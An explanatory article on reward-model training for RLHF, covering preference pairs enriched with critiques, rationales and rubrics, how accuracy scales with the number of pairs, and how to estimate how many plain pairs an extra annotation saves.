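# How much preference data an extra annotation saves when training reward models

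## Reward models, preference pairs and what can be added to them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of language models need reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adapting a language model to its users, the reward model stands in for those people. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mention other uses in *RewardBench 2*, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model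 picks the one to keep.

Training a reward model takes a large number of comparisons. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used a million for Llama 2's reward model. Because each comparison takes an annotator's time, several research groups have tried adding information to each one beyond which response was preferred, in the hope that fewer will be needed.

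### From a comparison to a score

Suppose the prompt is "Which city is further north, Rome or New York?" Answer A is "Rome. It lies at about 41.9 degrees north, New York at about 40.7." Answer B is "New York is further north, which is why its winters are so much colder. Both cities are well worth a visit." An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. It is a plain pair if it contains nothing else and an enriched pair if it has at least one further annotation.

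A preference label usually combines several people's judgments. For Nvidia's dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five annotators judge most pairs independently, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no option for a tie, so that annotators would look harder at small differences, but they could declare both answers invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three differed too much and the 22% on which the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise comes from removing hard cases, so the remaining pairs are easier to learn from and be tested on than the ones people actually face.

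To turn such labels into a scoring function, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to a difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Developers take a trained language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single score. They then adjust the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

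−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the half-trained model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The probability of the observed label is then σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 can't be interpreted on its own. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has a size of one minus the probability of the observed label, which is 0.31 for the original scores and 0.69 for the swapped ones. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap therefore hardly changes the model.

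### Reward-model accuracy

Researchers test a reward model on preference pairs held out of training. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. A model that scored at random would be right half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy well below 50% on a large test set means the model has learned a real pattern but applies it in the wrong direction. Chance accuracy also depends on the test format. Malik and colleagues set one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers it to 25%.

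Accuracy is a coarse measure because a gap of 0.01 between the two scores counts as much as a gap of 3. Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. *Llama 2* (2023) breaks down the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness model by how strongly annotators preferred the winner. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the model reached 80.7% where one answer was "significantly better" and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, with 63.2% overall. Removing the close pairs would raise the overall figure by several points without any change to the model, so accuracies from different test sets are not comparable. Meta's researchers nonetheless treat accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the quality of the final chatbot, and most work on enriched pairs adopts that assumption.

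### What a plain pair leaves open

Suppose answer A is correct, but is also shorter than answer B, contains figures, and begins with a one-word sentence. The label "A is better" doesn't show which of these is the reason, and a reward model that has learned to favour short answers ranks this pair correctly. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a binary preference conveys at most one bit of information. In their robotics example, a person wants a robot arm to fetch a box large enough for some toys, and in every training comparison the large box is red and the small one blue. The reward model can reach zero training error by using colour alone, and will then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

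Further annotations are attempts to narrow this down. For the Rome pair they might look like this:

| Annotation | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength rating | the comparison | A is "much better", 3 on a scale of 1 to 3 |
| Critique | one answer at a time | On B: "Names the wrong city. Cold winters are no evidence of latitude, and the last sentence is irrelevant." |
| Rationale | the comparison | "A is better because it names the right city." |
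| Marked span | words within an answer | "New York is further north", marked as disliked, reason: inaccurate |
| Rubric | the prompt | Names Rome (weight 3); supports the answer with latitudes (1); answers in the first sentence (1) |

The strength rating is the cheapest of these and the easiest to put into the loss. Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the score difference, giving −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), with a larger m for more distinct answers. With m = 3, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, so the model has to push the scores of A and B much further apart. Wang and colleagues tried the margin on their own pairs and found no gain on the benchmark RewardBench (91.5 with and without it). Multiplying the loss by m instead raised the score to 92.7. Meta dropped the margin in its next generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)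 gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". An extra annotation may therefore help less as the number of pairs grows.

Critiques and rationales differ in a way that matters for experiments, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A critique assesses a single response and needs no preference label. In the work of Ye and colleagues, a language model (the annotating model) writes one for each response separately. A rationale explains why one response was preferred to the other, so it requires the label. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) obtains rationales by asking a language model why the preferred response won. Experimenters can therefore add critiques to test pairs without giving away the preferred response, which a rationale of this kind would reveal.

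Marked spans show which parts of a response an annotator liked or disliked. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to choose the better of two long responses, highlight what they liked and disliked in each, and tick reasons from a list. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response and only 0.5 liked ones. They agreed moderately on which response was better but hardly at all on the exact spans. The researchers attribute the low agreement on spans to annotators leaving out points they would have endorsed if asked. The full protocol took only slightly longer than the choice alone (455 seconds per pair against 419), apparently because annotators spent most of their time reading.

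Unlike the other annotations, a rubric belongs to the prompt, so one rubric can serve any number of answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines it as a structured set of criteria, each covering a distinct aspect of quality such as factual correctness or tone. In the version that *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies, a judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is a weighted sum of the results. With the weights in the table, A earns 5 points and B earns 1. B's point is for giving an answer in its first sentence, even though the answer is wrong, and the plain label would not record it.

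### Three ways an annotation can enter

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts earlier attempts to train on explanations by whether they use them as inputs, as targets, or as priors on the model itself. The annotations in enriched pairs can be used in the same three ways, and the choice determines what a comparison with plain pairs can show.

An annotation can be an input during both training and testing. Ye and colleagues append each critique to the answer it concerns, so that the network scores the two together. They do this for both training and test pairs, and the same annotating model writes new critiques for the test pairs. If a strong model has written "names the wrong city" under B in the Rome pair, the reward model can reject B without knowing any geography, because it only has to recognise a negative critique. A higher accuracy then mixes what the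 reward model learned from its pairs with what the annotating model knows, and the benefit lasts only as long as somebody supplies a critique for every answer to be scored. Hase and Bansal warn that free-form human explanations often reveal the label outright. When they do, the effort of human labelling is mistaken for an improvement in the model. Extra text does not always help, either; in *C2* (2026), rubrics that a reward model had generated for itself made its judgements worse.

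Alternatively, the annotation can serve as an extra training target. The model learns to predict both the preference and the annotation, and the total loss is the preference loss plus a weighted penalty for predicting the annotation badly. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot navigation. People compared two paths in 350 queries and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network has one output for the reward and a second for the reasons, and the error on the reasons enters the loss with a weight of 0.2. The second output can be ignored after training. Just and colleagues do something similar with written rationales, but they train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Since the enriched and plain models see the same text at test, any gap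 between them must have come from training.

Studies disagree on whether explanations help as training targets. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained simulated agents to pick the odd object out of a set and found that predicting explanations helped more than receiving them as input. In one experiment, colour, shape and texture all pointed to the same object during training, but each agent's explanations mentioned only one of these features. When the features later pointed to different objects, the agents chose according to the explained feature more than 85% of the time. Hase and Bansal, surveying work on text, found no case in which natural-language explanations as targets had improved performance on the task, and they considered explanations more promising as inputs. The two results may well be compatible,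 because the agents started with very little knowledge, while a large pretrained language model may already contain most of the information in an explanation. Reward models for chatbots are large pretrained language models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the results from robots and simulated agents.

Finally, the annotation can constrain which features may explain the label. Hwang and colleagues convert a reason such as "it picks up the large box" into a vector and split the model's representation of each robot trajectory into a part that lies along this vector and a remainder. The loss requires the first part to account for the preference. In the stricter of their two versions, it also pushes the remainder to score both trajectories equally, so that colour cannot determine the preference. The trained model scores new trajectories without needing reasons. Hwang and colleagues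 report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of their baselines when the test conditions differ from training, for instance with the colours swapped. This comparison depends heavily on the choice of test pairs, because a model that had learned colour would do just as well if large boxes were red in the test set too.

### How many plain pairs would have done the same?

The equivalence ratio measures how much data the extra annotation saves. It is the number of plain pairs needed to match the accuracy a reward model reached with enriched pairs, divided by the number of enriched pairs. If it takes 3,000 plain pairs to match the accuracy from 1,000 enriched ones, the ratio is 3. The best-known claim of this kind, from Ye and colleagues, is that one high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 plain pairs.

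The question does not always have an answer. Both models must judge the same held-out pairs with the same information. If only one of them reads critiques at test time, the ratio measures how many plain pairs make up for the lack of a critic, which is useful to know but is not a saving in training data alone. The ratio is also measured at a particular accuracy and number of pairs, and may differ at others, as Meta's experience with the margin suggests.

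Most importantly, plain pairs must be able to reach the target accuracy. In the boxes example they cannot, because every large box in training is red. Even ten thousand more such comparisons would not separate size from colour, so no number of plain pairs equals one stated reason. Ordinary preference data is rarely that extreme, but an experiment can still run out of plain pairs before reaching the target, and it then gives only a lower bound on the ratio.

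## Reading a curve of accuracy against the number of pairs

A scaling curve plots reward-model accuracy against the number of training pairs. To obtain one, an experimenter trains a reward model on, say, 8,000 pairs, measures its accuracy on a fixed set of held-out pairs, and then repeats the process from scratch with 16,000. An equivalence ratio compares two scaling curves, one for plain pairs and one for enriched pairs, and most of the problems that can affect the ratio can also affect a single curve.

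Testing one model repeatedly during a single pass through the data takes less compute than training a separate model for each number of pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model sees each pair only once, so each test can be plotted against the number of pairs seen so far. But the number of optimisation steps rises with the number of pairs, so low accuracy at the left end of the curve may come from too few steps. Large batches make this worse. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained on 15 million pairs in batches of 10,000, so a model had taken only ten steps after the first 100,000 pairs.

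### Why the horizontal axis is logarithmic

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same width, whether it runs from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs or from 32,000 to 64,000. This scale suits reward models because multiplying the data by the same factor tends to raise their accuracy by a similar amount. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on their validation set by about 1.1 percentage points.

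Going from 8,000 to 64,000 pairs takes three doublings and adds about 3.3 points of accuracy. The first 8,000 extra pairs provide a third of that gain, and the last 32,000 provide another third. On a linear axis, such a curve rises steeply and then appears to flatten, which readers easily mistake for an approaching ceiling. On a logarithmic axis, it is straight and bends only if the gain from each doubling shrinks.

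Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points of accuracy. Within the range they tested, doubling the model's size therefore improved accuracy roughly as much as tripling the data.

### The start near chance

A new reward model has a randomly initialised output layer, so its accuracy begins near 50% and may stay there as the first pairs are added. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, every model's loss was barely better than chance.

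Gao and colleagues tested whether the small runs had too few optimisation steps by going over the same data four times. The policy they then optimised scored no better on the gold model, whereas one pass over four times as many pairs did substantially better. Larger models did not leave the flat part of the curve with substantially fewer pairs than small ones, although the researchers say that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up.

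The figure of 2,000 depends on what the model has already learned. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage called preference-model pretraining. Before the model saw any pairs from the target task, they trained it on millions of comparisons assembled from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. Their largest model then needed fewer pairs on most target tasks, and the benefit was greatest below about 10,000 pairs. At 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but had no visible effect on smaller ones. At 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

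Preference-model pretraining thus raises accuracy more when there are few pairs than when there are many. Critiques or rationales could do the same. If they help only at a few hundred pairs, they may be providing something the model could have learned from free forum data.

### Two formulas for the rest of the curve

Once a curve has left the flat stretch, researchers usually describe it with one of two formulas. The simpler is a straight line on the logarithmic axis:

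accuracy = a + b log n,

where n is the number of pairs. The slope per doubling is b log 2 and is the same everywhere. A published value of b is useless without the base of the logarithm: 0.015 means 1.5 points per doubling in base 2, 1.0 with natural logarithms and 0.45 in base 10.

The alternative is a power law with a floor under the error:

error = E + A n^(−α).

E is the error that would remain however many pairs were used, so the ceiling on accuracy is 1 − E. Each doubling of the number of pairs multiplies the remaining distance to that ceiling by 2^(−α). With α = 0.25, each doubling closes about 16% of the remaining distance, so accuracy rises by less each time.

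Over a modest range, a line and a power law can be impossible to tell apart. For example, three invented curves agree at 8,000 and at 64,000 pairs. One is a line that rises by 1.07 points per doubling. The other two are power laws, one with E = 0.26, A = 0.75 and α = 0.25, and the other with E = 0.168, A = 0.421 and α = 0.10.

| Accuracy (%) at | Line | Power law, α = 0.25 | Power law, α = 0.10 |
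|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 62.9 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| 8,000 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| 16,000 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| 32,000 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| 64,000 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| 1 million | 73.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Ceiling | none | 74.0 | 83.2 |
| **Pairs needed for 73%** | 0.7 million | 32 million | 1.4 million |

Between 8,000 and 64,000 pairs, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 points. With a test set of 5,000 pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so we couldn't tell which curve is right from an ordinary experiment in that range. Yet the number of pairs needed for 73% accuracy differs between curves by a factor of more than forty. Anyone who converts a gap in accuracy into a number of pairs faces this uncertainty when the target accuracy lies beyond the last measured point.

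The straight line misleads mainly at large numbers of pairs, because it has no ceiling. The error can go unnoticed because the line in the table would need almost thirty more doublings to pass 100%. The line also fails at small numbers of pairs, where it would put chance accuracy at about a quarter of one pair. The steeper power law reaches 50% at about 95 pairs and predicts worse-than-chance accuracy below that. Neither formula contains a flat stretch, so points from that part of the curve don't belong in the fit.

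Fitting a power law always produces an estimate of the ceiling, E, even when the data barely constrain it. In the table, two power laws that fit equally well have ceilings nine points apart. The estimate is trustworthy only if the measured points themselves bend. A smooth formula can also miss sudden changes. In the largest *WorldPM* run, with 72 billion parameters, the training loss dropped abruptly at about 12.6 million pairs. A curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted this drop. Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret it as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

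Many published curves, including those of Gao and of *WorldPM*, show test loss rather than accuracy. Loss can improve when accuracy does not. If a model widens the score difference on a correctly ranked pair from 0.8 to 2, the loss on that pair falls from 0.37 to 0.13, but accuracy does not change. A power law in the loss therefore does not prove that accuracy follows one. The reward of a policy optimised against the model follows yet another curve, which *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes as the square root of a logarithm.

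### What sets the ceiling

The best-known limit on accuracy is disagreement among annotators. Suppose that 80% of a pool of annotators would prefer A to B, and that the test label comes from one annotator picked at random from the pool. The best possible reward model scores A higher and matches the label 80% of the time. Two random annotators from the pool agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The agreement rate between annotators is therefore not a ceiling on accuracy, although papers often report the two side by side.

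In Stiennon and colleagues' tests on summaries of news articles, for example, labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, and a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with them 66.5% of the time. The model could still have had room to improve, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. If all the pairs were equally contested, a model could reach an accuracy of about 79%. If about a third were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be 66.9%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth. The model had also trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, so it may have lacked the right kind of data.

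A reward model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time. On a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model that learns from many annotators can average out some of their individual noise.

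Noise in the test labels lowers the ceiling on measured accuracy. Random noise in the training labels mostly makes accuracy rise more slowly, because additional pairs average it out, but they don't average out a bias that all annotators share. Combining several judgments into each test label raises the ceiling, as does removing close calls from the test set. In Meta's Llama 2 results, accuracy was much higher on clear preferences than on near-ties, which suggests that the ceiling can differ widely between kinds of pair.

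The base model also limits accuracy. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained several reward models on the same 26 million pairs. With base models from Meta's Llama 3 series, the average score over seven benchmarks was 72.3 at one billion parameters, 77.1 at three billion and 85.8 at eight billion. With so many pairs, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the differences. Size isn't the only factor, since an eight-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 series reached only 79.3 on the same data. A ceiling measured with one base model is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling for another.

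Finally, the training pairs may differ from the test pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues took 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each set. On RewardBench, a common test of chat, safety and reasoning, the model reached 84.4% with pairs from StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so the training pairs do not have to match the test's subject matter. When the mismatch is bad, accuracy may even fall as pairs are added. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and finds that larger training sets did not always raise accuracy on RewardBench and sometimes lowered it.

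### The published curves

| Study | Training pairs | Parameters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000–64,000, human | 160 million–13 billion | Held-out summary pairs | About 1.1 points per doubling |
| Askell and colleagues | 500 to tens of thousands, after millions from the web | Up to 52 billion | Held-out pairs from summarisation, ethics and common-sense tasks | Web pairs help most below about 10,000 |
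| Bai and colleagues | Up to about 130,000, human | 13 million–52 billion | Held-out dialogue pairs | Roughly a straight line on a log axis |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 90,000, labelled by a model | 3 million–3 billion | Held-out pairs with the same labeller (loss) | Near chance below about 2,000, then improving |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 15 million, forum votes | 1.5–72 billion | 12 outside test sets (loss) | Depends on the kind of test |
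| Liu and colleagues | Up to 16 million, mixed sources | 8 billion in the final run | Average of six benchmarks | Rises with curated pairs, nearly flat with raw ones |

The slope of 1.1 points comes from one measurement in one domain, and later studies give reasons not to apply it to other domains. Bai and colleagues found steadier trends when they modelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately than when they mixed the two. They also report patterns too complicated for a simple trend on the summary comparisons from Stiennon's team, which are the data behind the 1.1-point slope. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* finds that the effect of dataset size varies between datasets, and contrasts Stiennon's modest slope with another reward model whose accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples.

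The studies from 2020 to 2022 mostly tested on held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs. The two from 2025 tested on outside benchmarks, which is closer to how people use reward models but makes the curves harder to interpret, because the accuracy at each point also depends on how much the test data differs from the training data.

### One average, several curves

*WorldPM* has the clearest evidence that different abilities follow different curves. Wang, Lin and colleagues sorted their test sets into three groups. On the adversarial sets, which contain answers that read well but include a planted error or miss the question, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. The objective sets have checkable answers in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Large models improved steadily on more of these sets, while small ones improved little or not at all. On the subjective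 sets, which record the preferences of particular people or AI judges, more data brought no clear improvement at any model size.

*WorldPM* attributes the flat curve to style. As training went on, its models became more neutral towards length and rich formatting, which some of the subjective test labels reward. If that is right, the curve is flat only for this combination of forum votes as training data and chat preferences as the test, and accuracy might well rise with other training data. The Skywork results suggest the same. On pairs recording the choices of real Chatbot Arena users, *WorldPM*'s seven-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, while Skywork's eight-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% after training on 26 million curated pairs from many public sources. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the data, and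 some of Skywork's pairs may resemble the test pairs more closely. Still, it would be too strong to conclude from *WorldPM* that subjective preferences do not scale.

Averages also hide saturation. Liu and colleagues trained a second version of their best model with additional pairs that they had first discarded, then recovered by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The first two rows below come from RM-Bench, which varies the style of the two answers to make the better one easier or harder to recognise. The other rows come from RewardBench 2.

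| Accuracy (%) | 26 million pairs | With the recovered pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 97.0 | 97.6 | 0.6 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 86.5 | 93.5 | 7.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 97.3 | 0.6 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.2 | 67.8 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 83.1 | 5.5 |
| **RewardBench 2, average** | 84.1 | 86.5 | 2.4 |

Each category has only two data points, too few to show the shape of a curve, and each column is a single model. Still, the average gain of 2.4 points doesn't reflect the gain in mathematics or in safety, which had only 3.3 points left to gain. Precise instruction following had the most room to improve but gained little.

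Averaging accuracy across a benchmark can produce a misleading finite ratio between enriched and plain pairs. Suppose a benchmark has two equal halves, and each doubling of plain pairs raises accuracy by two points on the first half and by nothing on the second, so the average rises by one point. If critiques add three points on the second half only, the average rises by 1.5 points, which looks like one and a half doublings of plain data, even though no number of plain pairs would have improved the second half.

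Choosing a single benchmark is no safer than averaging over several. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks did not reliably improve.

### What curation does to the count of pairs

The number of pairs on the horizontal axis is hard to interpret without knowing how the pairs were selected and labelled. The Skywork team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines and code execution where needed. Language models then labelled a larger set, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the result and used its mistakes on the human-verified pairs to choose which pairs the language models labelled next. Eight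 rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage filtered the rest automatically. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained purely on human-verified pairs, and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model so far.

Liu and colleagues plotted separate curves for raw and curated data, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million raw pairs did not raise the model's score above what it had reached with only a small, carefully chosen seed set. With curated pairs the score kept rising, and swapping the labels of rejected pairs raised it further. In the final training run, about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for the model to outperform the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

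Two curves plotted against the same number of pairs can differ because of how the pairs were checked and selected beforehand. A curated pair reflects the judgments of human checkers, language-model judges and earlier reward models, even if the new model is trained only on a plain label. If an experimenter carefully filters the pairs with the extra annotation but not the plain ones, the gap between the curves will include the effect of the filtering. The first Skywork stage also picked pairs that resembled the model's current mistakes, so the slope of its curve doesn't predict how much the same number of randomly chosen pairs would improve accuracy.

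The gain also depends on how annotators check the pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the seed model's average from 71.0 to 71.4. With the full protocol and its tools, the average rose to 74.2. Both results would appear on a graph as human-curated pairs.

### Signs of an untrustworthy curve

The most common fault is measuring accuracy at too few dataset sizes. Two points always lie on a straight line, and a power law with three free parameters can usually pass through three, so a perfect fit to so few points isn't evidence that the curve has that shape. More sizes also make the estimated slope more precise. If every measured accuracy has a random error of half a percentage point, two sizes one doubling apart give a slope with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points per doubling. If the true slope is around one percentage point per doubling,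 that is barely precise enough to distinguish a rising curve from a flat one. Four sizes, each twice the last, reduce the standard error to 0.22.

An error of half a point is realistic. Before comparing their annotation methods, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three subsets of similar composition and got final scores up to 0.6 points apart. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided human checking is smaller than that difference. A curve from one seed (the random number that fixes the initial output layer and the order of the pairs) and one draw of pairs shows none of this variation. Even a smooth curve from a single run tested at intervals can be half a point too high throughout.

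Accuracies below 50% need an explanation before anyone fits a line through them. With 500 test pairs, a model at chance has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so 47% is unremarkable. With 5,000 test pairs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and 47% suggests that the model is applying a pattern backwards or that the labels were swapped. In either case, the low value lowers the left end of the curve and makes the fitted slope steeper. If it is on the curve for pairs without the extra annotation, it also makes the pairs with the annotation look better than they are.

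The hardest fault to spot is a data mixture that changes as the number of pairs grows. This tends to happen when a project collects pairs over months. Bai and colleagues say that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the work and that its quality probably improved, so a curve that followed the order of collection would reflect better labels as well as more of them. Larger collections are often more varied too, and Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that diversity and volume both improve reward models. Shuffling the whole pool once and drawing each smaller training set from the next larger one fixes the problem.

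## Turning a gap between two curves into a number of pairs

The gap between a plain and an enriched scaling curve has a height and a width. The height is the difference in accuracy at the same number of pairs, which an experiment measures directly. The width is the horizontal distance between the curves at the same accuracy, and on a logarithmic axis it gives the equivalence ratio. A height of two accuracy points can correspond to a small or very large width, depending on how steeply the plain curve rises.

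### Reading the ratio off the graph

The saving at a target accuracy, expressed as a ratio, is the number of plain pairs needed to reach it divided by the number of enriched pairs needed. This ratio is calculated at several targets across the range of accuracies that both curves cover.

The target accuracy usually falls between the results at two tested sizes. Suppose 4,000 enriched pairs give an accuracy of 67.0%, while 8,000 plain pairs give 66.4% and 16,000 give 67.6%. The target is halfway between the two plain results. On a logarithmic axis, halfway between 8,000 and 16,000 is about 11,300, so the ratio of plain to enriched pairs is 2.8. On a linear axis, the halfway point is 12,000 and the ratio is 3.0. The difference between the two interpolation methods grows when the tested sizes are further apart.

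A fitted formula can also estimate accuracy between the tested sizes. *Assessing Data Efficiency in Task-Oriented Semantic Parsing* (2021) uses a power law with a floor and finds it reasonably accurate when the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The formula's three fitted parameters are a poor basis for comparing curves, because small changes in the data shift all of them together, as *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) warns. The number of pairs at which a curve crosses a given accuracy is much more stable if the crossing lies within the tested range.

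Noise can make a curve dip as pairs are added and cross the target more than once. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore plots the best performance at or below each data budget, which never falls as the budget grows. But the best of several noisy results is too high on average, and the bias grows with the number of results. If the plain curve has eight tested sizes below the target and the enriched curve has three, the plain curve has more chances of a lucky run, so the ratio comes out too low.

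Experimenters should fix the targets before they see the curves. The ratio can differ severalfold from one end of the band to the other, so anyone who sets the target afterwards can choose which ratio to report.

### Averaging over the whole band

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) provides a good example of the whole procedure in text classification. It compares two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. The first adds a new output layer (a "head") that picks a category. The second uses a prompt to turn each example into a sentence with a missing word, such as a yes-or-no question followed by a gap, and reads the answer from the word the model fills in. The prompt gives the model information about the task, much as a rationale gives a reward model information about a preference.

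They trained both versions on 10 examples, then on steadily larger sets up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. Across eight tasks, this took 1,892 training runs. At each size, they recorded the best performance reached so far.

To summarise the gap, Le Scao and Rush joined the results at the tested sizes with straight lines and computed the area between the two curves over the band of accuracies that both reach, subtracting any part where the head did better. The area is in examples times accuracy, so dividing it by the height of the band gives the average width of the gap in examples. To estimate the error, they left out one of the four head runs and one of the four prompt runs, recomputed the average for all 16 combinations, and took the standard deviation.

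They also ran a control that replaced meaningful answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model had to learn from the training examples which name stood for which answer.

| Task | Prompt over head (examples) | Prompt with names over head | Real answer words over names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 | 150 ± 252 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 | 299 ± 81 |
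| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 (lower bound) | 309 ± 320 | 74 ± 56 |
| COPA | 288 ± 242 | not tested | not tested |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 | 404 ± 68 |
| WSC | 281 ± 137 | not tested | not tested |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 | −354 ± 166 |

On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt hurt performance by the equivalent of 424 examples. An annotation can also make a reward model worse, in which case its equivalence ratio is below 1. On COPA the error is almost as large as the estimate. On MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the prompt kept almost all of its advantage when the answer words had no meaning, so most of the advantage came from some other feature of the prompt format. A large saving therefore doesn't prove that the content of the extra text helped.

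These figures are differences, which mean little without the size of each dataset. MNLI has about 393,000 examples and CB has 250, so the 90 examples saved on CB are a proportionally larger saving.

The average width also depends mostly on the top of the band. Suppose a reward model reaches 60%, 63%, 66% and 69% with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 enriched pairs, and needs twice as many plain pairs to reach each level. The ratio is 2 everywhere, but the width rises from 500 pairs to 4,000. The average width is 1,750 pairs, and more than half of it comes from the top third of the band. For an equivalence ratio, it is better to compute the same area with the number of pairs on a logarithmic axis. This gives an average number of doublings, 1 in this example, and 2 raised to that number is the typical ratio.

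Any such average also assumes that a point of accuracy counts equally everywhere on the curves. Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curves, which raised the advantage on CB and MNLI and lowered it on COPA and BoolQ.

Their error estimates are probably too small. If each point were the average of four runs, the spread among the leave-one-out results would understate the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. They used the best run instead of the average, so that factor is only a rough guide. All 16 combinations also use the same validation examples, so the estimates omit the uncertainty from sampling those examples.

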